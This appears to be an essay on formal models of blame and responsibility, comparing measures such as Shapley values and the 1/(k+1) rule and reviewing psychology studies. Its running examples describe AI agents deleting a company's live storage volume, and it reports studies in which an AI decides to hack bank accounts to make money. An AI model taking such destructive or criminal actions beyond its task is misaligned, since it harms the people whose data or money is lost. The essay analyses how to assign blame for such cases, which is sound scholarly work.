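A full model of coordination would have to cover everything the fishermen might have tried, such as lobbying for catch limits or installing sensors on the boats. Friedenberg and Halpern think this may be impossible in practice, so they represent the result of each attempt as an epistemic state with a cost. Installing sensors, for example, might lead to a state in which each man has a much lower probability of overfishing.

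Let G be the group, E₁ the epistemic state in which we are grading it, and φ the outcome. The calculation is the one for an individual, with epistemic states in place of actions. We compare E₁ with every epistemic state E₂ that the group could have brought about at a finite cost, and the group's degree is the largest result. For a single E₂, the result is

gb_N(G, E₁, E₂, φ) = max(0, Pr₁(φ) − Pr₂(φ)) × (N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)) / N,

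where Pr₁ and Pr₂ are the probabilities in E₁ and E₂, and c(G, E) is the expected cost to the group of bringing about E, including the cost of its members' own actions. It makes no difference whether the fishermen would have wanted to pay for sensors, only whether they could have. A larger group never gets a lower grade than a smaller group within it, because it could have done anything the smaller one could.

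### How to divide the group's blame

To divide the group's degree among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value. Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time, in random order. Each agent's contribution is the amount by which the group's degree rises when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For n agents, agent j's share is

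Σ [(|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)! / n!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)],

where the sum runs over every group G that contains j, and |G| is the number of agents in G.

The reason for choosing the Shapley value is that, as the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985, it is the only rule that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the whole group's degree, renaming the agents makes no difference, and an agent's share never falls if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises.

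In the deletion example, agents A and B both know the volume is live, and each is certain that the other will delete it, so each one's individual degree of blameworthiness is 0. Suppose they could have agreed to hold back by exchanging messages, at a total cost of 1 unit, and N is 10. Their degree as a group is then 1 × (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. Neither could have saved the records alone, so the agent that joins first contributes 0 and the one that joins second contributes 0.9. Each joins second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.45.

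The shares are unequal if one agent had more power to prevent the loss. If A could also have locked the volume without B's help, at a cost of 4 units, A's individual degree is 0.6. The group's degree is still 0.9, because sending messages has a lower cost.

| Order of joining | A's contribution | B's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average (share) | 0.75 | 0.15 |

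In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a seven-member committee needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no and the bill fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six members would vote yes with probability 0.6. She also believed that each member who applied social pressure, at a cost of 100, would raise that probability by five percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. The next table shows how the grades change when one of these details changes.

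| Member whose beliefs and costs we use | Whole committee's degree | Member's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only three points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others start at 0.4 instead of 0.6 | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

If pressure is less effective, the committee's degree falls but the member's share rises slightly, because her vote matters more when the group has fewer good options. Even the member who votes yes gets a small share, since she could have pressured the others.

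Dividing the blame raises the fishermen's grades from almost nothing, but it can lower the grade of someone who could have done a lot alone. If N is 5,000, which fits the published figures, the member in the top row has an individual degree of blameworthiness of about 0.17 for voting no instead of yes, more than twice her share of 0.073.

The shares add up to the total only if we calculate them all from the same epistemic state, costs and N. It isn't clear what a group's epistemic state would be, and Friedenberg and Halpern allow either one member's beliefs or those that society considers reasonable. If we grade each committee member by her own beliefs, as in the table, the shares come from different totals, and we have no reason to expect their sum to equal any of those totals.

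### Blame for lost performance

In Friedenberg and Halpern's model, each agent acts only once. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways of dividing blame among agents that make a series of decisions towards a shared goal. Each agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The blame to divide is the difference between the best performance the team could have achieved and the performance we expect from its actual policies. For any group within the team, we can also calculate how much performance would have improved if that group had chosen its best policies while everyone else kept theirs.

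They consider several properties that a method of dividing blame should have:

- **Validity:** the total blame is never more than the lost performance.
- **Efficiency:** the total blame equals the lost performance.
- **Rationality:** no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent that contributes nothing to the loss gets no blame.
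- **Contribution monotonicity:** an agent's blame depends only on its contributions, and never falls when they rise.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent that switches to a policy under which the team does at least as well, given what the others are doing, never gets more blame for it.

The Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity, so it can punish an agent for making the best of a bad situation. Suppose agents A and B process jobs together. B is supposed to check the work but skips its checks. A can either work fast or double-check everything itself. The number of jobs they complete in an hour depends on both choices:

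| | B checks | B skips its checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A works fast | 10 | 0 |
| A double-checks | 4 | 3 |

If B skips its checks and A works fast, the pair loses all 10 jobs. A could have saved 3 of them by double-checking. If B had done its checks, A could not have improved on working fast, so A's Shapley value is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If A double-checks instead, the pair loses only 7 jobs. A can't improve on that while B skips its checks, but if B did them, A could raise output from 4 jobs to 10 by working fast. A's Shapley value is then (0 + 6)/2 = 3, so its blame doubles even though it made the better choice.

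Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity at once, so changing the formula won't remove the conflict.

The Banzhaf index, another rule from game theory, can also assign too much blame. It averages an agent's contribution over every possible group of the other agents, weighting each group equally. In the example where two of three deletion requests are enough, an agent that holds back saves the volume only if exactly one of the other two also holds back. This happens in two of the four possible groups, so each agent's index is 1/2. The three indices add up to 3/2 for a single loss, whereas the Shapley value gives each agent 1/3, for a total of 1.

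Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each group in the team, we divide the improvement it could have made equally among its members, leaving out any agent that never contributes to an improvement. An agent's blame is its average share over all the groups, counting 0 for groups it doesn't belong to. In the job-processing example, A's blame falls from 2.67 to 1.17 when it double-checks, as it should. But the total blame for both agents is only 2.67, although the pair lost 7 jobs. Average participation satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares only policies that leave the same set of agents able to contribute to an improvement.

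One of their experiments tests how the methods handle teams whose members have to change together. Four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path, and all four always choose the upper one. The team earns a reward at each step only if at least m agents choose the lower path, and pays a penalty otherwise. Here is the total blame as a multiple of the lost performance:

| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
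| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

(These figures come from applying the definitions to the set-up. They fit the pattern that Triantafyllou and colleagues report.)

Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame for the improvement it could have made alone. It has performance monotonicity, but it assigns no blame when an improvement requires two or more agents to change, as the individual degree of blameworthiness did with the fishermen. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more blame than the improvement that group could have made, and it assigns none in the same cases. Average participation assigns almost no blame when all four agents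 must change. If the aim is to account for a failure to coordinate, the Shapley value does best here, despite the way it treated A.

### When we don't know the agents' policies

These calculations require the agents' policies, which an investigator may have to estimate from records of what the agents did. An error in the estimate can give an agent more blame than it deserves. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore require that uncertainty about the policies never give an agent more blame than it would get if the investigator knew them. They call this requirement Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

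They test three ways of calculating the Shapley value from a set of plausible policies:

- Using a single best estimate of the policies typically gives an agent too much blame, and the excess grows with the uncertainty.
- Using whichever plausible policies perform best keeps the total within the true loss, but an individual agent can still get too much.
- Finding the lowest blame that each agent could have under any plausible policies protects every agent, but it assigns less and less in total as the uncertainty grows.

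When Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the cautious approach to all the methods, average participation stays closest to the grades it would give if the policies were known. This is partly because it assigns less blame to begin with; as they point out, a method that never assigned blame would be perfectly robust. The cautious Shapley value deviates further from the grades it would give under known policies, but it consistently assigns more blame. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign no blame even when the uncertainty is small.

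### When some of the harm was unavoidable

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* applies the Shapley value to the probability of a harm. A group's value is the probability of harm when its members act as they actually did and all other agents do whatever makes the harm least likely. Each agent's degree of responsibility is the average amount it adds to a group's value by joining.

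In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. A crash happens only if neither car stops.

| Cars whose behaviour we keep fixed | Lowest possible probability of a crash |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
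| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's degree is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. The first car's degree is higher because it had the better chance of stopping. The two degrees add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the chance of a crash if both cars had braked, and nobody is responsible for it.

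This method doesn't account for what the agents believed or what they would have had to give up to act differently. If A and B delete a live volume, each gets 1/2, even if each was certain that the other would delete it.

(The paper also calculates how often the cars should brake if they weigh responsibility against their other rewards. But the formula it uses there gives a crash probability of 0 when neither car brakes, which contradicts the table, so the resulting braking rates of 0.42 and 0.625 are unreliable.)

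### Joint and several liability

Courts don't have to divide a loss before compensating the victim. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full loss from one wrongdoer, such as the full $100 from Suzy for the bottle she and Billy broke. That wrongdoer can then try to recover part of it from the others. If the vendors of agents A and B were both liable and B's vendor was bankrupt, A's vendor would bear the entire cost.

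Friedenberg and Halpern think the more reasonable conclusion to draw from joint and several liability is that the law considers more than blame when it imposes penalties, not that it considers each party fully blameworthy. Shares of blame are more likely to matter afterwards, when the party that paid tries to recover money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases where the damage each party does depends on what earlier parties did, and found that the results agreed well with some case law.

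Some philosophers doubt that we can always divide responsibility among a group's members. Cooper (1968) compares a group's wrongdoing to a stew whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of the flavour. If he is right, we can still grade the group, but in some cases we shouldn't require the members' shares to add up to the group's grade.

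### Choosing between the individual and the group

The clearest sign that we should have graded the agents as a group is that each agent's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0, even though together they could have prevented the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. Another sign is that each agent's excuse depends on having correctly predicted that the others would behave just as badly.

Grading agents as a group adds nothing if they could not have made any arrangement that would have reduced the harm. For example, if agents A and B had no way to exchange messages, the group's degree is 0. But if an engineer could have connected them, the group should have included the engineer. The group may instead be too large if one agent could easily have prevented the harm by itself, because dividing the blame could then hide how much that agent could have done.

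Sometimes it makes more sense to treat several components as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) does this when modelling the group as a single, goal-directed agent correctly predicts its behaviour, including how it responds to interventions. One example is a learning system with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward. The actor maximises the critic's prediction and the critic minimises its own error, but together they behave like one agent that maximises the reward. It would be natural to give such a system a single grade and decide separately which part to repair.

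A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues suggests that whether it is useful to treat a group as a single agent depends on how the group makes decisions. Five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens between them voted on how much pollution to allow, and the researchers tried to predict how the results would shift when the citizens' preferences changed. Compared with assuming that the results would stay the same, treating each country as an agent reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

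A group can fail this test and still be blameworthy. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, the fishermen are to blame for not behaving like an agent with a common goal when they could have.

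## How well the grades match people's judgments

Psychologists have tested the 1/(k + 1) rule mostly with team games, because the rules of a game fix how individual results combine into a win or a loss. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had participants count triangles in complicated diagrams alongside three computer players. Depending on the condition, the team won if the four players' errors added up to six or less, if nobody's count was off by more than two, or if at least one player was exactly right. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was for the result. The 1/(k + 1) rule predicted these ratings better than a simple but-for test.

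The rule didn't predict that players whose counts were further off would get more blame for a loss, even when a smaller error would still have lost the game. Because all four players had the same role, the game also couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that people divide a fixed amount of blame among the players who failed. If everyone has to succeed and three players fail instead of one, the rule lowers each one's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/3, and dividing the blame equally gives the same numbers.

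### Teams whose members have different roles

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, separated the two explanations by giving team members different roles. In their first experiment, 83 education students read about four chefs on a television show. Two chefs each make a starter, one makes the main dish and one makes the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter succeed. In the second experiment, 61 psychology students played a computer game with the same structure.

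The following table shows the blame that participants gave to a chef whose starter failed, or to the corresponding player in the second experiment.

| Who else succeeded | Equal split | 1/(k + 1) | First experiment (seven-point scale) | Second experiment (0 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The other starter chef | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| The main-dish chef | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
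| The main-dish and dessert chefs | 1/2 | 1 | Not tested | 6.95 |

An equal split can't explain why the second row is lower than the third, since three people failed in both. The 1/(k + 1) rule can, because if the other starter succeeded, we have to imagine it failing before this chef's starter matters, whereas a good main dish brings the team closer to a result that depends on this chef.

But the rule exaggerates the differences. It predicts that blame will rise when the main dish succeeds, and in neither experiment did it rise significantly. A player whose whole team failed got 83% as much blame as one whose failure was decisive, where the rule predicts a third as much. (People may not use a rating scale in proportion to the blame they have in mind, so the order of the ratings is a fairer test than their size.)

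The second row also helps decide between versions of Halpern and Pearl's test. When the other starter succeeded, the team needed only a better main dish and dessert to win, so the 2005 update and the modified test do not count the chef's failed starter as a cause of the loss and give it a degree of 0. Only the original test gives it 1/4. Participants gave this chef a good deal of blame, which favours the original test, although some of that blame may have been for cooking badly rather than for causing the loss.

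When all four chefs failed, participants blamed the main-dish and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs, even though each of the four has degree 1/3. Zultan and colleagues explain this by counting the ways in which a person could have become decisive. A starter chef becomes decisive only if the main dish and dessert both succeed. The dessert chef becomes decisive if the main dish and either starter succeed, which gives two routes. They replace k with

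N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes along each route. For the dessert chef, N = 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so the degree rises to 1/2. A starter chef has one route of two changes and stays at 1/3.

A third experiment tested this with 40 people recruited online and a new game. To succeed, the team needs one essential player and either a second player or both members of a pair. If everyone fails, the 1/(k + 1) rule gives the essential player and the second player 0.5 each. The revised rule, which counts routes, raises the essential player's grade to 0.6. Participants gave the essential player 19.25 out of 20, the second player 15.35 and each member of the pair about 13, which is the order the revised rule predicts.

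### How important someone seemed beforehand

If any one of several bystanders could have stopped an attack and none did, the 1/(k + 1) rule gives each of them degree 1, however many there were, because each one's inaction was decisive. Yet people feel less responsible in a crowd. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, suggest that people also consider how critical someone seemed before anyone acted. One of ten bystanders is not critical in the way a lone bystander is.

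In one study, 40 people rated how critical a player was in various team games, and then how responsible the player was for the results. The criticality ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a simple rule that assigns criticality 1 to a player whose success is necessary and divides it equally among players who can replace one another. For the responsibility ratings, the 1/(k + 1) rule alone had a correlation of 0.77, and a weighted combination of that rule and criticality reached 0.90.

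Criticality and how close a player was to being decisive each affected people's judgments. When criticality was held fixed, the mean responsibility rating was 48 out of 100 if two changes were needed to make the player decisive, 58 if one was needed, and 82 or 90 if the player was already decisive. Participants also compared players from two teams of four in which everyone had failed. In the first team, one success would have been enough, so each player was decisive. In the second, all four had to succeed, so three other results had to change before a player became decisive. Participants held the player in the second team more responsible, the opposite of what the 1/(k + 1) rule predicts.

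### Expected responsibility or expected change in probability

The criticality ratings provide indirect evidence about which kind of expectation people use. Suppose each of the other three players in a team of four will succeed with probability 1/2. We can calculate what a player should expect from failing:

| Measure | One success is enough | All four must succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the probability of losing | 1/8 | 1/8 |
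| Expected responsibility for a loss | 1/8 | 0.47 |
| Criticality under the sharing rule | 1/4 | 1 |

The rise in the probability of losing is the same in both games, because it equals the probability that this player's result will be decisive. Lagnado and colleagues tested this probability as a model of criticality, and its correlation with the ratings was only 0.62. Expected responsibility at least ranks the two games correctly.

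Participants rated importance rather than blame, so this result doesn't clearly favor the degree of blame over the degree of blameworthiness. Lagnado and colleagues also point out that the relative fall in the chance of winning gives almost the same predictions as the sharing rule. When all four players must succeed, one failure removes the whole chance of winning, however small that chance was. People may therefore consider changes in probability, but as proportions rather than the absolute differences that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use.

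Experiments on unusual actions bear more directly on beliefs. When an outcome requires two people's actions, observers tend to say that the person who rarely acts that way caused it more. Kirfel and Lagnado (2020) argue that this is because of what that person knew. Someone whose partner always acts can foresee that joining in will produce the outcome, while the partner has no reason to expect the other person to act. Beckers reports that the judgments reverse when either action would be enough, so that the person who usually acts gets the higher rating. He says that Kirfel and Lagnado have trouble explaining this reversal and that his own measure explains both patterns.

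His measure does produce the reversal. Suppose, as with the reliable and hesitant assassins, that one agent acts with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each knows the other's habits, and this time both act. Ignoring costs, the grades are:

| Measure | Either is enough: usually acts | Either is enough: rarely acts | Both needed: usually acts | Both needed: rarely acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
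| Degree of blame | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Beckers's degree (α = 0.5) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.35 |

All three measures reverse, so the finding gives no reason to prefer Beckers's. When either action is enough, both agents expect to cause the outcome with probability 1 if they act, so the difference between them comes entirely from the other term in his formula, the degree of blameworthiness without costs.

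The size of the gap would be more informative, because when either action is enough, the agent who rarely acts gets a ninth of the other's degree of blameworthiness but more than half of the other's blame. Another test would be to make both agents ignorant of each other's habits. All three measures then predict equal ratings, whereas a theory based on how unusual the action is still predicts a difference. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, describe a similar dispute about actions that break norms, with some researchers pointing to the norm-breaking itself and others to what the agents had in mind. Kirfel and Lagnado's question was about causation, so applying the answers to blame requires a further assumption.

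### Wrongness and punishment

The psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that people judge how wrong an action was mainly by the agent's mental state, but that their judgments of punishment also depend on the outcome. This helps explain why one grade can't serve every purpose. Agent A's degrees of blame and blameworthiness depend on what it believed, not on whether the volume was live, so they fit judgments of how wrong the deletion was, though only partly, because neither includes what A wanted. For punishment, people would also want to know whether A caused a loss, which the degree of responsibility shows. Beckers's degree depends on both beliefs and actual causation, so it is closer to a judgment about punishment.

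People sometimes give more weight to a choice than to its outcome when they judge responsibility. In *The dice are cast*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev (2010) had participants judge teams of three computer players. Each player chose one of three dice, which differed in price and in their chances of a high roll, and the team won if the total passed a threshold. A player could choose a good die and still roll badly. Both the choice and the roll affected responsibility ratings, but more participants based their ratings on the choice than on the roll, contrary to the result of an earlier experiment by Cushman and others.

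### Judgments about AI systems

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. In every study, a user and an AI system contribute to hacking bank accounts, and participants rate each of them from 0 to 100.

In the first study, the user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In one version of the second study, the user tells the AI to hack the accounts, and the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. The rule doesn't predict this reversal if we model the hacking as requiring both the user's instruction and the AI's action, because each then has a degree of responsibility of 1 in both cases. Beliefs may explain some of the reversal, since participants also thought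 the party they blamed more was better able to foresee the loss.

The third study swapped the roles. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's instructions got about 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that did the same on a human's instructions. Participants also rated the human's foresight higher, 76 compared with 52. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. None of the measures has a term for freedom to refuse, because they all assume that the agent could have chosen differently.

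Carro and Lagnado added parties to the story in two more studies. In one, they mentioned a developer who had skipped safety tests, and ratings of the user fell but ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the other, they described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different. In a causal model, dividing one necessary step into two leaves the user's degree of responsibility at 1.

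Carro and Lagnado compare this fall to the way people spread responsibility when an outcome has several sufficient causes. But the language model directed the tool, so neither component was redundant. If anything, participants thought the loss was less likely to have happened without the user when the AI had two components than when it was a single system. The two conditions also used groups recruited for different studies, so differences between the groups could account for some of the fall.

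Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for accidental harms among the victim, the company deploying an AI system, its user and the AI itself. Each juror judged two of four cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted business data. Among the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. Blaming the AI correlated only weakly, at about 0.1, with jurors' views on whether everyday AI systems can plan or feel.

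The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Some of this was rescaling, in which the remaining parties' shares grew in proportion until they added up to 100%. In 26 of the 95 answers where rescaling was possible, the victim or user received more than rescaling alone would have given them. If a company graded only people and firms, its reviewers might therefore blame the user for something they had first attributed to the AI.

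Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and had been able to prevent it. These answers predicted the order of fault fairly well. Among parties that had unintentionally caused harm, the one with more of these factors got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault. Parties with identical answers got shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffling. The formal measures have counterparts for causation and the ability to act differently but not for duty, so two agents with the same causal role and beliefs get the same grade even if only one had the job of protecting the records.

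### What agreement with intuition can show

Chockler writes that the degree of responsibility captures people's judgments "at a qualitative level". The team games support that claim as long as the players are about equally critical, but they provide less support for the exact formula. In the games that Lagnado and colleagues used, the predictions of the 1/(k + 1) rule and of a simple but-for test correlated at 0.97. Combined with criticality, the two fitted the responsibility ratings almost equally well, at 0.90 and 0.89. However, only the 1/(k + 1) rule gives any responsibility to a player who wasn't decisive, as participants clearly did.

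The grades' agreement with people's judgments in a few simple games may not extend to longer chains of events. Lagnado and colleagues take seriously a criticism by Glymour and others that philosophers' intuitions about causation cover only a small part of the possible causal structures. They also suspect that people with a stake in a dispute are good at constructing causal models that favour their own side.

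A measure could match people's judgments perfectly and still assign blame incorrectly. A company that wants to predict how a jury will react to the lost records needs a measure that reproduces the jury's judgments, including any bias against the user. But to decide whether the user deserves a warning, it should not use a grade that falls by almost half when someone describes the AI as two components.

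## Which beliefs to use: the agent's own or those it should have had

Agent A deleted the storage volume believing there was only a 20% chance it was live. Suppose the volume carried a "production" label, which A could see but ignored. Such labels are sometimes out of date, but an agent that took this one into account should have put the chance at 90%. The formulas for blame work with either number and don't specify which to use.

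Chockler and Halpern distinguish three epistemic states: the one the agent had before acting, the one it should have had before acting, and the one it has after the outcome. Different legal theories, they point out, treat each of these as relevant to responsibility. We can call them the agent's actual beliefs, standard beliefs and later beliefs. Here are A's grades under each, if A still gives probability 0.5 to B deleting the volume, holding back has no extra cost, and α is 0.5:

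| Beliefs | Probability that the volume is live | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Later, when A knows of the loss but not what B did | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three measures are proportional to the probability that the volume is live, so replacing 0.2 with 0.9 multiplies each grade by 4.5. Switching measures changes A's grade by at most a factor of two. In this example, the choice between A's own beliefs and those it should have had affects the grade more than the choice of measure.

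A standard has to cover all the relevant beliefs, not just the obviously wrong one. If A should have noticed the label, perhaps it should also have expected B to notice it and not delete the volume. Lowering the probability that B deletes the volume from 0.5 to 0.1 raises A's grades under the standard to 0.855, 0.81 and 1.26.

### The doctor and the driver

In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about this side effect. The drug was harmless in every causal model he considered possible, so his degree of blame is 0 on his actual beliefs. A lawyer might reply that the side effect is well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. If he had, he would have known the drug was dangerous for this patient, and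 on those beliefs his degree of blame is high.

The lawyer's argument corrects two of the doctor's beliefs, but we could correct only the first. The doctor's degree of blame depends on how much he should have found out. Suppose that 30% of his patients have high blood pressure and that the drug kills all of them. His degree of blame would be 0.3 if he had read the literature but not measured the patient's blood pressure, and 1 if he had done both.

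Including a test result in the standard also makes blame depend on luck again. Suppose a second doctor, just as ignorant, gives the drug to a patient whose blood pressure is normal. A test would have shown the drug was safe, so the second doctor's degree of blame is 0, although he took the same risk. Likewise, if A's standard beliefs included the result of a conclusive check, A would get no blame for carelessly deleting a volume that turned out not to be live. A standard based only on the label still assigns blame for such near misses.

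Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who drinks several bottles of beer, sets off and runs over a pedestrian. He may honestly have thought an accident unlikely, but they don't want to grade him on that estimate. They recommend using the beliefs the agent should have had, and say that their definition lets us "plug in whatever probability distribution we consider most appropriate". They give no general rule for deciding which distribution is most appropriate.

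Unlike the doctor, the driver knew the important fact, that he had been drinking, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose he put the chance of killing someone on the way home at one in a million, when he should have put it at one in 10,000. Correcting his estimate raises his grade a hundredfold, but only to 0.0001, because even drunk drivers usually get home without killing anyone.

These measures fall short partly because they ignore how bad the outcome is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a disputed definition of negligence that accounts for this by comparing the expected loss (its probability times its size) with the expected benefit of taking the risk. Under that definition, taking a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone can be negligent if the only benefit is saving a taxi fare.

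### Hindsight and damages

The driver's grade is 1 when it is based on his later beliefs, because the pedestrian would be alive if he hadn't driven. The doctor's grade also rises after the patient dies. Chockler and Halpern note that the doctor may still think the patient died of something else, but he will now consider it more likely that the drug was responsible.

Later beliefs are suitable for calculating damages, as with Joe's bill for his neighbour's cold, but not for judging carelessness, because A's degree of blame under those beliefs is 0.75 whether it ignored a label or had no label to read.

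Hindsight can also affect the choice of standard beliefs. Once the records are gone, reviewers may find it obvious that the agent should have relied on the label. A company could guard against this by checking how many of its other volumes labelled "production" are live. If 90% are, then 0.9 is a reasonable standard whatever happened to this one.

### When ignorance is an excuse

The argument for using an agent's actual beliefs is that it can act only on what it believes. Actual beliefs are also the right ones for judging intention, and Halpern suggests using them for intent and standard beliefs for liability. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes liability models that require actual knowledge from those that require only reasonably foreseeable consequences.

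Philosophers disagree about when someone is to blame for acting in ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the main positions, using the example of a pilot who takes off without noticing that the gust lock is still holding the plane's control surfaces in place.

Strong internalists, including Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy, hold that the pilot is blameworthy only if she is to blame for her ignorance. Since we don't directly choose our beliefs, we have to trace her ignorance back to an earlier "benighting act" (Holly Smith's term), such as skipping the pre-flight checklist. But if the pilot skipped the checklist without realising this was wrong, we have to go back further. The chain can end only at an act she consciously believed to be wrong. Zimmerman and Levy conclude that blameworthiness is much rarer than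 we assume, and Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever be sure of it.

Weak internalists also base blame on the agent's own beliefs, but they require less. Philip Robichaud argues that if your brake lights fail and cause a fatal accident, you can be blameworthy even if you believed only that it would have been good to check them, not that you had to. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who know they don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status are blameworthy for killing it, unless they believe something of substantial moral significance compels them to. Levy argues against Robichaud that when a person has no decisive reason either way, trivial factors determine the choice.

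Capacitarians, such as George Sher and Randolph Clarke, hold that people can be blamed for harm even if they were unaware of the danger, as long as they could and should have noticed it and had a fair opportunity to. So they can blame someone who burns down a house by forgetting to turn off the stove. Levy replies that people whose minds have wandered don't realize it, so they would remember the stove only by luck. Fernando Rudy-Hiller, another capacitarian, later added a requirement that the person be aware of the risk of a lapse.

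On quality-of-will views, blame depends on the attitude an action expresses, such as indifference to other people. Someone who has always been careful with the stove but forgets it once may not have expressed any such attitude. James Montmarquet and William FitzPatrick instead look for faults in how the person formed their beliefs, such as carelessness.

These positions support different grades for A. A strong internalist has no reason to replace 0.2 with 0.9, and would also ask whether A believed the deletion was wrong, which none of the three measures takes into account. A weak internalist could say that a recognised 20% chance of destroying a company's records already justifies some blame. A capacitarian would use 0.9 if A was able to take the label into account. Someone who holds a quality-of-will view would need to know why A ignored the label, whichever number is used.

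The capacitarian's question is easier to answer for software than for people. Sher says people have the relevant capacity if they would have noticed the danger in a range of similar circumstances. Engineers can run A repeatedly on slightly different versions of the task and count how often it takes the label into account. If A does so in 95 of 100 runs, it has the capacity. Levy's point about luck still applies, because the agent's output may be partly random. But this randomness excuses A more than it excuses the company, which let an agent with a 5% failure rate delete volumes.

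### Consequences the agent never considered

The ignorant doctor gets a grade of 0 because he never considered a model in which the drug kills. A doctor who considered such a model but gave it probability 0 would get the same grade, because the formula for the degree of blame adds nothing for a situation that has probability 0 or is missing from the agent's epistemic state.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also assume, for simplicity, that all the models an agent considers possible contain the same variables. To grade A for the loss of the backups, we must therefore give every one of its models a variable for the backups, even if A never thought about them. We then have to represent A's unawareness as a firm belief that deleting the volume leaves the backups intact.

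The right remedy depends on whether the agent dismissed the danger or never considered it. An agent that dismissed the danger misjudged the evidence and needs better judgment. One that never considered it had nothing to judge and no reason to look for evidence, so it needs information about how backups work. An investigator should therefore record whether the agent considered a consequence, as well as any probability it assigned.

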